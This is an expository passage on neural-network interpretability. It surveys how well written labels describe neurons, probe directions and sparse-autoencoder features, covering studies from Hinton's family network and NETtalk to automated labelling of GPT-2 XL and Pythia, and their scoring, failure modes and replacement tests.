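A coined word makes a concept easier to mention, but someone still has to find out what the word means. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple qualities of a response, such as being short, flattering or wrong, and asked the model to describe each word. They then replaced the word in the prompt with its description and checked whether the effect was the same. On average, the coined words produced 92% of the change seen in the training examples, the longer descriptions 83%, and the best single-word synonyms 39%. For these qualities, longer descriptions in existing English worked almost as well as the coined words.

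Some descriptions worked without making sense to people. The model gave "lack" as a synonym for a coined word trained to produce one-sentence answers. Asking the model for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut a different Google model's median response from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call this a "machine-only synonym". It has the right effect on the output but would mislead a person who took it as an explanation. All of these coined words stand for kinds of response, so they do not show how well the method would work for a hidden unit's role.

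### Has anyone searched well enough?

A missing name may mean only that nobody has found the right description. People often explain new things by combining familiar words, and Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that a description may be possible for any concept. But they say it could be too long to be practical. People could describe a house each time they mentioned one, but without the word it would be harder to talk about houses or to form words such as "houseboat".

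Several of the cases above suggest that better searching would help. Dawson's units would have looked irregular to someone who didn't know about interval cycles, and the helix would have meant little without the physicists' formula. Hinton did not try to label every unit, so he could have missed a good name for one of his three unlabelled person units. The search is much harder in larger networks. Schut and colleagues compare finding meaningful new concepts in AlphaZero to finding a needle in a haystack.

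For a person unit in the family network, a computer could generate every short description from a fixed list of kinship terms and compare each one with the unit's 24 activations. If none fitted, that would be good evidence that the unit's role had no short name in that vocabulary, though it might still have a name in a richer one.

A wider search also makes it easier to find a name by chance. The 46,656 three-word strings can match less than 1% of the possible divisions exactly. But if the search accepts descriptions that are wrong about up to two of the 24 people, each description covers 1 + 24 + 276 = 301 divisions. Multiplied by 46,656, that is about 14 million, more than the total number of divisions. Many strings are meaningless or overlap, so the true coverage would be much smaller. Still, a near match found after a long search is weak evidence unless the description also predicts the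 unit's response to new people. Hinton's network has no input units for new people, so a loose name for one of its units would be hard to test this way.

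## How well do written labels fit the neurons of language models?

Hinton labelled units by looking at their weights, but his network had only 30 hidden units. GPT-2 XL, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has 307,200 neurons, and there are far too many possible texts to list those that activate each one. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, a more capable model, to label every one of these neurons, then scored how well each label fitted. Most of the labels scored poorly. In later tests, even the high-scoring labels were wrong about many inputs and were a poor guide to how the neurons affect the model's output.

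### From activations to a score

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run many text excerpts through the model and record the neuron's activation on each token, which is a word or part of a word.
2. Show a second model the few excerpts that activated the neuron most, with the activations marked, and ask it for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give a model this label and some other excerpts, without the real activations, and have it predict the activation on each token.
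4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

The score is the correlation between the two sets of numbers. If s_i is the predicted activation on token i, a_i is the real one, and s̄ and ā are their averages, then

score = Σ_i (s_i − s̄)(a_i − ā) / √(Σ_i (s_i − s̄)² × Σ_i (a_i − ā)²)

A score of 1 means that the real activations rise in exact proportion to the predicted ones, and a score near 0 means that the predictions are no help. Suppose a neuron has the label "days of the week":

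| Token | Predicted activation | Real activation |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10 | 8 |
| Friday | 10 | 10 |
| table | 0 | 0 |
| run | 0 | 0 |
| Philadelphia | 0 | 2 |

Both columns average 4. The numerator is 100 and the denominator is √(120 × 88), or about 103, so the score is 0.97. But if the neuron ignores Thursday and Sunday, adding those two tokens to the sample lowers the score to 0.48. Neither the neuron nor the label has changed, so a score means little unless we know how the tokens were chosen.

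### Most labels scored poorly

According to OpenAI's summary of the work, over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had a label that scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority of labels scored poorly. Most of the neurons with good scores were not very interesting, and GPT-4 failed to make sense of many interesting ones. People wrote better labels than GPT-4 did. Scores improved when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples and revised its label after seeing the neuron's activations on them. They also improved when a stronger model wrote the labels, and when the researchers trained the network under study with a different activation function.

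A label can score poorly because it is wrong or because the model that makes the predictions misuses a good label. The neuron may also have no short description, which OpenAI said could happen if the neuron responds to many distinct things or to a single thing that people have no word for. The low scores therefore show that the procedure usually failed, but not how many of these neurons a better procedure could label.

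Cost is no longer much of an obstacle to labelling large numbers of features. The research group EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million learned features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with the Llama 3.1 model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

### False alarms and misses

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the best of these labels in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They picked 300 at random from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8, which made up 0.6% of the total.

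For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each one in a sentence. If the neuron stayed inactive on a fitting phrase, that counted as a false alarm. Huang and colleagues also searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each fitted the label. Strings that did not fit counted as misses. The researchers checked the test sentences by hand, found more than 95% of them valid and excluded the faulty or ambiguous ones.

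On average, 36% of the phrases that fitted a label left its neuron inactive, and half of the strings that activated a neuron did not fit its label. These examples come from four of the labels:

| Label | Correct | False alarm | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | "Wednesday" | "Thursday" | A sentence about Philadelphia |
| Four-digit years | "1959" | "2003" | A sentence about revamping a website |
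| Reflexive pronouns | "themselves" | "herself" | A sentence about twisting a doorknob |
| Names of mathematicians, scientists and artists | "Einstein" | "Stephen Hawking" | A sentence about a software engineer |

The labels were still far better than chance. Huang and colleagues combined the two error rates into a measure called F1, which is 1 for a perfect label. The labels averaged 0.56, while labels paired with random neurons scored zero. But within this group of 300, labels with higher scores from the original procedure did not tend to have higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1).

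The test was strict in that it counted any activation above zero, so a weak response to an unrelated word was as much of a miss as a strong one. A label that describes only a neuron's strong activations could do badly on this test and still be useful, as long as readers know it covers only those.

Some labels were too vague to test precisely. More than 30% of the labels for GPT-2 XL contain the phrase "related to". A similarly vague label, "mentions of pizza and related food items", might cover all Italian food or only the ingredients of a pizza. It is also unclear whether a question mark should activate a neuron labeled "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium for labels, since its expressions have exact meanings.

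### Why the strongest activations mislead

The original scoring used ten excerpts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues show how a bad label can get a perfect score on such a sample. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001", so half of what the label covers is wrong. The five top excerpts all contain "2000", so the label fits them. The error can show up only if a random excerpt contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts will is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

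Many earlier studies with human judges were even weaker, because they showed people only the inputs that activated a neuron most and asked whether the label matched. The label "words" would pass that test for every neuron in a language model. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested many common measures by making massive changes to the record of which inputs fit a label. These changes should alter the score from a sound measure, but many of the measures gave the same score as before.

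The inputs that activate a neuron most can also share a pattern that comes more from the collection of texts than from the neuron. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this in Google's language model BERT, which represents a sentence by 768 numbers in its final layer. They treated each number as a neuron and looked up the sentences that activated it most in four collections of text. For neuron 221, the top sentences among questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they were about historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described people taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who had seen only one of these collections could have confidently written a label that was wrong for the other two.

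Neuron 221 was not unusual. Across the four collections, neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. Pairs of annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were top sentences and which were chosen at random. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the top sets for neurons, but in only 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. But they also both saw a pattern in 82% of the top sets for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of the 768 numbers, so finding a pattern was no evidence that a neuron had a special role.

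Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. First, each collection covers a narrow slice of English and occupies its own region of BERT's internal space, so the sentences furthest out in a given direction differ between collections. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the top sentences in any direction are often neighbours, which tend to share a topic even if the direction doesn't represent that topic. Third, the annotators' imagination contributed. One annotator found 40 patterns in 25 sets, while another found 23 patterns in 40 sets.

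The result for random directions may not carry over to GPT-2 XL. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied a layer's final output, to which BERT applies no activation function, so little makes a feature line up with a single unit there. The neurons that Bills and colleagues labelled do have an activation function. Even in BERT, some directions kept the same meaning across all four collections. For 1.6% of pairs of a common word and a neuron, the word became steadily more frequent in all four collections, or steadily less frequent in all four, as the neuron's activation rose. Chance alone would produce almost no such pairs.

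### Asking people about the whole range

Checking a label against every input, including those that activate the neuron only weakly, would test it more fully, but this is expensive. Asking paid workers whether one label for one neuron fits each of 50,000 images would cost about $600. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) found a cheaper way to run this check for networks that classify images.

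Most labels fit very few images, so a small random sample would often contain no fitting image. Oikarinen and colleagues instead sampled mostly images that were likely to affect the correlation, using an image-and-text model called SigLIP to guess which ones a label fits. They then gave less weight to the images they had been more likely to pick, to correct for the bias in the sampling.

The workers were also unreliable, with an error rate of about 23%. These errors matter most when a label fits few images. If 100 of 10,000 images show a lizard, a worker would correctly mark 77 of them and wrongly mark 2,277 others. The researchers collected three answers per image and used Bayes' rule to combine them with SigLIP's guess into a probability that the label fits. Together the two techniques cut the cost by a factor of about 40.

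The main study tested labels from five methods on 100 neurons in each of two networks, giving 1,000 neuron-label pairs. Workers rated 180 images per pair. The best method reached an average correlation of only about 0.2, which means a straight-line prediction would account for about 4% of the variation (0.2 squared). Part of the shortfall comes from the measure, because a yes-or-no label such as "lizard" cannot predict how strongly a neuron responds to different lizards. Workers' errors lower the correlation further.

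The best method, Linear Explanations, was the only one of the five designed to fit the full range of activations. Two newer methods that use large language models did no better than simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is partly because the newer methods concentrate on the top images and so produce labels that are too specific. The study covered no language models, so its figure of 0.2 does not apply to GPT-2 XL, but labels based on top inputs have the same weakness in both kinds of network.

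### Four separate scores

A single score cannot show what is wrong with a label. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, therefore measure four things:

- **Clarity.** A language model writes new texts that fit the label, and the test compares the neuron's activation on these with its activation on ordinary text. If p is the share of pairs in which the written text has the higher activation, clarity is |2p − 1|. A share of 90% gives 0.8.
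- **Responsiveness** uses the same formula on existing texts. A model rates how clearly each text expresses the label, and the test leaves out the borderline ones.
- **Purity** shows whether anything else activates the neuron strongly. The test ranks the rated texts by activation. At each text that fits, it takes the share of fitting texts so far, and then averages these shares. If the first, second and fourth of four texts fit, purity is (1 + 1 + 0.75)/3, or about 0.92.
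- **Faithfulness** concerns the output. The test multiplies the neuron's activation by various factors while the model continues random texts. If a share R₀ of the continuations express the label when the neuron is at zero, and R is the highest share at any setting, faithfulness is (R − R₀)/(1 − R₀), or zero if no setting raises the share.

Puri and colleagues applied these measures to 1,000 randomly chosen neurons in single layers of Gemma-2-2B:

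| Measure | Layer 3 | Layer 12 | Layer 20 | Layer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Responsiveness | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Purity | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Faithfulness | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.011 | 0.025 |

The labels fitted the inputs moderately well. The fit was worst in layer 12, where a manual check of 50 neurons found that many responded to several unrelated things. The scores for layer 20 may be inflated, because Puri and colleagues had tuned their labelling method on that layer. Giving the label writer 50 example texts instead of 5 raised clarity in layer 20 from 0.63 to 0.69 and purity from 0.59 to 0.62, but faithfulness stayed at 0.01.

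They also examined labels that Choi and colleagues produced in 2024 for the neurons of a Llama model. The model that wrote these labels had been trained on labels that scored well at predicting the neurons' activations. The 10% of labels with the highest scores were only slightly better than the rest in clarity and responsiveness, and they were worse in purity. The training had raised the scores more than it had improved the labels themselves.

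### Do the labelled neurons affect the output?

A faithfulness of 0.01 means that changing a neuron almost never made the model write more about what its label describes. But the measure counts only increases, so it misses neurons that suppress a topic. It also multiplies the neuron's existing activation, so even a large factor changes little in a random text where that activation is close to zero. And a neuron can affect the output without producing more of what activates it. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which might make a capital letter more likely in the next word or help the model count sentences. In either case, turning it up would not fill the text with full stops.

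Huang and colleagues used a test that avoids this last problem. They gave GPT-2 XL tasks that depend on the concept in a label and copied activations from one prompt to another. For example, the model should complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The experimenter then replaces a neuron's activation on this prompt with its activation on "The year after 2000 is". If that neuron represents the year, the answer should change to 2001.

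Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron had such an effect. Earlier work had found that language models spread a concept over many neurons, so they also tested groups. They chose four concepts (numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations) that together cover about 80,000 of the labels. For each task they ranked a layer's neurons by how well the labels tied them to the concept, swapped the activations of the top few percent, and counted how often the answer changed as expected. On most tasks, swapping these neurons changed the answer as expected no more often than swapping the same number of random ones. Only the neurons labelled for numbers did somewhat better than random ones.

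When Huang and colleagues ranked the neurons by how strongly they responded to the concept in the test prompts, instead of by their labels, the effects were much larger. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons accounted for 80% of the effect. This ranking had an advantage because it used the same prompts as the test, but it shows that a good result was possible and that the labels were a bad guide to which neurons mattered. Someone who used the labels to decide which neurons to edit would have done about as well by picking them at random.

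A further experiment by Huang and colleagues suggests why single neurons had so little effect. They trained a simple formula to detect a label's concept from the activations of one or more neurons. Using one neuron, the formula reached an F1 of 0.60 with the labelled neuron and 0.29 with a random one. Using 16, it reached 0.73 with neurons that had similar labels and 0.69 with random ones. The concept was spread so widely over the layer that almost any 16 neurons could be used to detect it about as well. When a concept is spread this widely, a label can correctly describe what activates a neuron even though removing that neuron would have no noticeable effect.

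### Several labels for one neuron

All the labels discussed so far describe a neuron as if it had one role. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so some newer methods give each neuron a list of labels.

In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) collect 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, where earlier work used a handful from a narrower range. A program sorts the excerpts into five clusters by meaning, and a language model labels each cluster. Earlier work had marked one neuron in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning, but this method gave it labels for quantities and time periods, for personal experiences and opinions, and for the words "a" and "an" before certain nouns.

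The test of a label measured how often texts that fit it activated the neuron more than control texts did. A score of 0.5 is chance. A language model wrote the texts that fit the label. The table gives the results for GPT-2 XL and for a check in which each neuron received labels written for other neurons.

| Labels | Best of the five | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron's own | 0.85 | 0.65 |
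| Labels from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

The single labels from Bills and colleagues scored 0.64 on the same test. The fairer comparison is with the average label's 0.65, which is no real improvement. The score of 0.85 is for the best of five attempts, and the best of five labels from the wrong neurons scores 0.65. The gap between these two best-of-five scores in the first column does show that at least one label on the list usually fits well. The results were weaker for the neurons of a newer Llama model, at 0.71 for the best label and 0.52 for the average one.

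The method always makes five clusters, so five labels are not evidence that a neuron has five roles. Kopf and colleagues judge whether it has several roles from how similar the labels are. For one neuron, nearly all five labels mentioned units of time, which suggests that they describe a single role.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, let the number of labels per neuron vary. One model writes broad descriptions, another splits them into single conditions, and a program groups conditions with similar meanings. A third model then revises one label from each group up to five times, with feedback after each attempt on how well the label predicted the neuron's activations. The study covered the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers in three models. The table shows ranges across layers, and the score is the correlation described above.

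| Model | Labels per neuron | Score before revision | Score after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 |

Revision raised scores by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer of every model. But each score is for a single label, so these figures do not measure how well a neuron's labels together predict its activation.

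The number of labels a neuron receives is also a doubtful measure of how many roles it has. One Llama neuron received six labels, all about computer code, and three of them concerned comments or the "#" symbol that often begins one. Another received three: the word "Rolla", towns known for a particular institution, and any populated place in the world. All three describe places and differ mainly in how general they are. An older method gave the same neuron one label, the names of specific US cities, and listed eight examples, including Rolla, Corvallis, Auburn and Stillwater. All eight have universities, so "American college towns" might be a better label than any of the four. Testing it would require college towns outside the eight examples and similar towns without a university.

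The models that wrote the labels in these studies, such as GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. A stronger model might well find a pattern like this one unaided, but it would not help with neurons whose activations have no common pattern.

### Four ways a label fails

A label is **too broad** if it covers inputs that leave the neuron inactive. Bills and colleagues credit their teammate Leo Gao with finding a "don't stop" neuron and with first noticing that GPT-4's labels were too broad. The label "the word stop" would be too broad for a neuron that needs "don't" before it. Puri and colleagues describe a feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but is labeled "belt". Its responsiveness and purity were high because the texts that activated it did contain the word, but its clarity was low because newly written texts about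 belts did not activate it. New texts are the best way to expose this failure, and adding the missing condition to the label fixes it.

A label is **too narrow** if the neuron also responds to inputs the label leaves out. For example, "Rolla" is too narrow if the neuron also responds to Corvallis. This often happens when the label writer sees only the strongest activations, and including examples from a wider range helps prevent it. A label can also be too broad and too narrow at once. The neuron labelled "days of the week" ignored Thursday and responded to a sentence about Philadelphia, so neither widening nor narrowing the label would be enough on its own.

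Some labels **fit the inputs that activate a neuron but not its effect on the output**. The neuron may have almost no effect of its own, because many others carry the same information, or it may have an effect that the label doesn't describe, as with the full stops. An experimenter can distinguish these cases by swapping or removing activations and looking for any change in the output, not only for more of what the label describes. In the second case, the neuron needs another label for its effect.

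Some neurons have no single label. Puri and colleagues describe a feature that reacts strongly to "each" and also to many unrelated words, and another whose label captures its main concept but has low purity because the feature responds to other things too. From the activations alone, this can look the same as a label that is too narrow. If a neuron labelled "cats" also responds to cars, a wider label might cover both, or no such label may exist. Researchers can check by proposing a wider label and testing it on new inputs, as they did with the image units that responded to both cats and cars. If every proposal fails, the neuron needs a list of labels, each of which can be too broad, too narrow or idle.

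## Do other ways of dividing up a hidden layer take labels better?

Besides single units, people can label a group of similar activation patterns in a hidden layer, a weighted combination of units, or an item from a list that a second network has learned. These are often easier to label clearly than single units. But different methods divide the same layer into different parts. And when researchers replaced part of a language model with its written labels, the model performed little better than if they had deleted that part.

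### Grouping whole patterns

In 1987, Sejnowski and Rosenberg built NETtalk, a network that learned to turn written English into speech sounds. They clustered its hidden layer's activation patterns to see how the layer was organised. Clustering measures the distance between every pair of patterns, joins the closest pair into a group, and repeats until all the patterns belong to one tree. The groups reflected sensible relationships between letters and sounds.

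In *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, Bullinaria compared clustering with other methods on a similar network with 300 hidden units. The network reads a word through a window 13 letters wide and produces the sound of the middle letter. Clustering worked well at a coarse level, with vowels in one group and silent letters in another. It did worse with single words, grouping the pattern for the "i" in "give" with the one for "gibe", and "pint" with "tint". The network pronounced all 2,998 of its training words correctly, but someone who relied on the groups would conclude that it mispronounces "give" and "pint".

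One reason is that clustering treats all hidden units as equally important, while the output units give them very different weights. The distances between patterns were also too similar to be informative. For "i", they averaged 3.8 with a standard deviation of 0.8, so a pattern's nearest neighbours were often not much closer than the rest.

Principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of units that vary most across inputs, had the same problem. The first two components separated vowels, consonants and silent letters. But the first three together accounted for only 24% of the variation, and "give" was still in the wrong place.

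### Counting what each unit contributes

Sanger's contribution analysis (1989) takes the outgoing weights into account. It multiplies each unit's activation by its outgoing weight and then finds the main components of these products. Shultz and Elman, in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, adapted it to networks in which some connections skip layers. For input pattern i, sending unit j and output unit k, the contribution is

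c_ijk = 2 w_jk a_ij t_ki

Here w_jk is the weight, a_ij is the activation, and t_ki is the target output, which is either 0.5 or −0.5. A positive contribution pushes the output towards its target. A unit with an activation of 0.4 and an outgoing weight of 3 contributes 1.2 if the output should be on and −1.2 if it should be off.

Shultz and Elman trained networks to add two numbers and compare the sum with a third. The contributions had two main components. One separated "greater than" from "less than", with "equal to" in between, and the other separated "equal to" from both. The hidden unit mainly distinguished equal from unequal. The network needed no hidden unit for addition, because every unit already adds up its inputs, but someone who knew only the task might have guessed "addition" as the label.

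The components depend on how the researcher prepares the numbers. For networks that both added and multiplied, Shultz and Elman found three components that separated the operations and answers only in combination. A follow-up by Shultz, Oshima-Takane and Takane, *Analysis of Unstandardized Contributions in Cross Connected Networks*, left out the target and no longer rescaled the contributions to have equal variance. In one network, the largest component then separated "greater than" from "less than" and accounted for 51% of the variation, and the second separated multiplication from addition and accounted for 20%. The second analysis is preferable because it keeps the differences between the weights, which the method was designed to include and which rescaling to equal variance discards. Clearer labels alone would be a poor reason to prefer it.

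Weights alone can also mislead, which matters for labels like Hinton's that are based on weights. In *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky measured a unit's relevance by how much the network's error rose when the unit was removed. In one task, the correct output always matched input A, while inputs B and C were only partly correlated with it. The trained network had weights of 3.15 from A, 1.23 from B and 0.83 from C, yet only removing A made much difference to the error. The weights from B and C reflected correlations in the training data that were not needed for the task.

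In larger networks, even an accurate account of one unit's contribution may explain very little. Bullinaria describes a simple model in which researchers counted the input patterns for which removing a single contribution would have flipped an output. This was true of every pattern in the smallest networks that could do the task, but of none in networks with more than 150 hidden units.

### Directions and probes

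A direction is a weighted combination of a layer's units, treated as one quantity:

d = v₁y₁ + v₂y₂ + … + v_n y_n

A direction multiplies each unit's activation, y, by a weight, v, that the researcher chooses. In the Sutro Group's family network, three of the six person units encoded nationality, but one direction over all six separated the English from the Italians. "Nationality" is a better label for that direction than for any of the three units.

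A linear probe is a direction that a program fits to labelled examples. To look for nationality, the program would adjust the weights until d was high for the English people and low for the Italians. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) recount in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) used probes to read geographical locations and times from a language model's activations.

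A probe can also find a distinction that the network does not use. Bullinaria fitted a direction to separate the long "i" of "pint" from the short "i" of "tint". With 160 patterns, the direction separated the two sounds perfectly, but a direction could also be fitted to separate two randomly chosen groups perfectly. A layer of 300 units has so many possible directions that one will fit almost any division of 160 patterns. With 511 patterns, the fitted direction separated the two sounds well in training but failed on new words that the network pronounced correctly.

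Bullinaria could check the fitted directions because the network has one output unit for each sound, and the weights into those units are the directions the network uses. For the two "i" sounds, the two fitting methods gave directions 113 and 63 degrees away from the network's own. In a network with only 30 hidden units, the angles were 24 and 3 degrees. This check works only for a layer that feeds directly into outputs with known meanings, so it would not help with Hinton's person units.

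In the family network, directions can divide the 24 people in far more ways than single units can. A single unit can split them at 23 points at most, by putting everyone above some activation in one group, so six units give up to 138 divisions. Directions over the same six units can give up to 145,498, by a standard result in geometry. This makes a match with "nationality" or "married in" far more likely, but also a match with a division of no importance. Still, 145,498 is less than 2% of the 8,388,607 ways to divide 24 people into two groups. A direction that exactly matches a property chosen in advance is therefore fairly good evidence in a layer of six units, while in Bullinaria's layer of 300 it could be no evidence at all. Fitting the probe to random groups, as Bullinaria did, shows which situation applies.

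Probes can also go out of date. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), Dingeto fitted probes to a model and then kept training it. Within 1,500 steps, the probes performed close to chance. A simple linear correction restored them in all nine cases tested, which shows that the information was still in the model, but the old labels no longer fit the old directions.

The larger limitation is that a probe can find only what someone thought to look for. A researcher who never considered "married in" would not fit a probe for it.

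### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder needs no list of properties in advance. It is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active items from a long list. If x is the layer's list of activations, the autoencoder first computes the items and then tries to rebuild x from them:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each number in f is the activation of one item, and there are usually many more items than units. The function σ sets negative values to zero, and in some versions it keeps only the k largest values. Each item has its own direction in W_dec. The rebuilt activations x̂ are the sum of the active items' directions, each multiplied by its item's activation, plus a constant. Training minimises

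‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises codes that use many items, and λ sets how much this matters.

Suppose two units store three features as the corners of a triangle, as in the earlier example of superposition. Activations of −0.5 and 0.87 in the two units look like a mixture, but an autoencoder with one item for each corner can rewrite them as "item 2, at strength 1".

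Training doesn't reward items that people can name, so labelling is a separate step. As with neurons, a language model usually writes the labels after looking at texts that activate each item. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), one label describes "the" and other words common in legal text such as disclaimers and licences. A label's score measures how well a language model can use it to judge which of 200 texts activate the item. Half of the texts do, so guessing would score about 0.5. Across lists of about 32,000 items, the average score was 0.72, and a quarter of the labels scored above 0.8. These scores can't be compared directly with the correlations for GPT-2 XL's neurons, because judging whether an item is active is easier than judging how strongly.

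### What the items leave out, merge and miss

The rebuilt activations are never exact, and even perfect labels for the items cannot account for what is missing. The missing part affects how well the model predicts text. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025), Paulo and Belrose put a sparse autoencoder into one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, so that the later layers received the rebuilt activations. The model then predicted text about as well as an earlier version of itself that had seen only 10% of the training data. When they instead used a transcoder, a similar network that learns to produce a layer's output from its input, the model did about as well as the version that had seen 25%.

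The penalty on active items can also merge features that people would keep apart. Leask and colleagues give the example of three colours and three shapes. A short list could have six items, one for each colour and one for each shape, and a blue square would activate two. A longer list could have nine items, one for each combination, and a blue square would activate only one. If the penalty counts active items, merging halves it. If the penalty adds up their activations, and the colour and shape directions are at right angles, it falls from 2 to about 1.41. In the family network, the same penalty would favour a single item for "English grandparent" over separate items for "English" and "oldest generation".

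Leask and colleagues found such mergers in GPT-2 by training another sparse autoencoder on the item directions. An item for "Einstein" broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". "Einstein" is a good label for what activates this item, but it leaves out the simpler parts that the item shares with others.

Items can also absorb one another, as Chanin and colleagues described in 2024. For example, an item for words that start with L may stay off for "lion" because a separate item for "lion" already covers it. The label "starts with L" is then right about most words but has exceptions that the label doesn't explain. Paulo and Belrose found no absorption in their autoencoders, but the available measure was designed for a different part of the model.

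The lists also change from run to run. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations, in the same order, from different random starting weights. A program then paired each item in one list with an item in the other to make the directions of the paired items as similar as possible overall. They counted an item as shared if its incoming and outgoing directions were both matched to the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 out of 1. Only 42% of items were shared for Pythia 160M, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, where the list had 131,000 items. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a list's items appeared in no other list.

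This table gives three of their pairs, with each label's score in brackets:

| Label in the first run | Label of its partner in the second run | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Adverbs of frequency, such as "often" (0.94) | Adverbs of frequency (0.99) | 0.97 |
| Percent signs after numbers (0.95) | Percent signs after numbers (0.97) | 0.75 |
| Abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations (0.87) | One or a few characters inside a longer word (0.56) | 0.10 |

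The last row is the troubling one, because the first label fits well and the second run has nothing like it. A good score shows that a label fits its item, but not that the model itself divides its activations that way. The type of autoencoder matters too. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used shorter lists and a different activation function, found that runs shared over 90% of their items.

A longer list can capture more of what a layer represents, but its items are not always simpler. Leask and colleagues compared eight lists for the same layer of GPT-2, ranging from 768 items to 98,304, by adding single items from a longer list to a shorter one. Some items improved the reconstruction, so the shorter list had missed something. Others made it worse because they duplicated items already there, sometimes combining several of them. The researchers conclude that these lists are neither complete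 nor made of the simplest possible parts, and suggest choosing the size that suits the task.

### Replacing part of a model with its labels

If the labels captured what the items do, someone could throw away the part of the network that computes the items' activations and work them out from the labels instead. Paulo and Belrose tried this with the transcoder for the sixth layer of Pythia 160M. It has 32,768 items, of which 32 are active at a time. The procedure is close to the one suggested earlier for Hinton's network, with idealised values in place of real activations:

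1. A language model writes a one-sentence label for every item, based on texts that activate it.
2. For each new text and each item, Llama 3 8B reads the label and rates from 0 to 9 how strongly the last word should activate the item.
3. A correction adjusts the ratings so that each item is active about as often, and as strongly, as it really is.
4. The 32 highest values replace the real activations, and the rest of the model runs as usual.
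5. The experimenters measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next word.

Testing 10,000 texts took 327 million ratings. When every item was replaced, the model did about as well as a version trained on 10–15% of the data. Deleting the layer's output gave a similar result, so a predictor that ignored the labels and rated every item as inactive would have done almost as well.

Replacing only some of the items still hurt the model's performance. Replacement did slightly less damage than deleting the same share of items when Paulo and Belrose started with the items whose labels scored best, and more damage than deletion when they chose items at random. Without the correction in step 3, they could not maintain the model's performance when replacing even 20% of the items.

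The main problem was false alarms. For a typical label, Llama correctly recognised about 80% of the cases in which the item was inactive. Because 32,736 items are inactive at any moment, the other 20% amounts to about 6,500 false alarms, compared with 32 items that are really active. At 99% accuracy there would still be about 330. Accuracy on inactive items would have to reach about 99.9% for false alarms to be as few as real activations. The correction removes most false alarms, but it also switches off many items that should be on.

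Readers can therefore learn what an item is about from a label that is still far too imprecise to replace the item. "Words common in legal text" would be a fair description of many items, and the model may depend on the differences between them. The test also put the labels at a disadvantage in some ways, because they were only one sentence long and the model used to read them, Llama 3 8B, is weak by the standards of late 2026. When Paulo and Belrose based the correction on the test texts themselves, the rewritten model did better than one with the layer deleted. They suggest writing labels that contrast an item with its closest neighbours.

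### Networks trained to have few connections

Another approach is to change the network so that its parts are easier to read. Hinton did this in 1986 with weight decay. Mozer and Smolensky went further and removed whole units. They trained a network whose output should be on if inputs A and B are both on, or if all four inputs are off. One hidden unit learned the rule about A and B, and the other learned the case where all inputs are off. They estimated the relevance of the first unit at 1.49 and the second at 0.17. Without the second unit, a simple rule describes the whole network, but the network gets only 15 of the 16 cases right. They wrote that for some purposes people may prefer a simple network that is right 95% of the time to a complex one that is always right.

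Gao and colleagues at OpenAI applied a similar idea to language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They forced most of a model's weights to zero during training, so each unit had few connections. They looked for the smallest part of the model, or "circuit", that could still do each of several simple tasks. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text about equally well. When they removed only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed, so the rest of the model had no spare copy of the mechanism.

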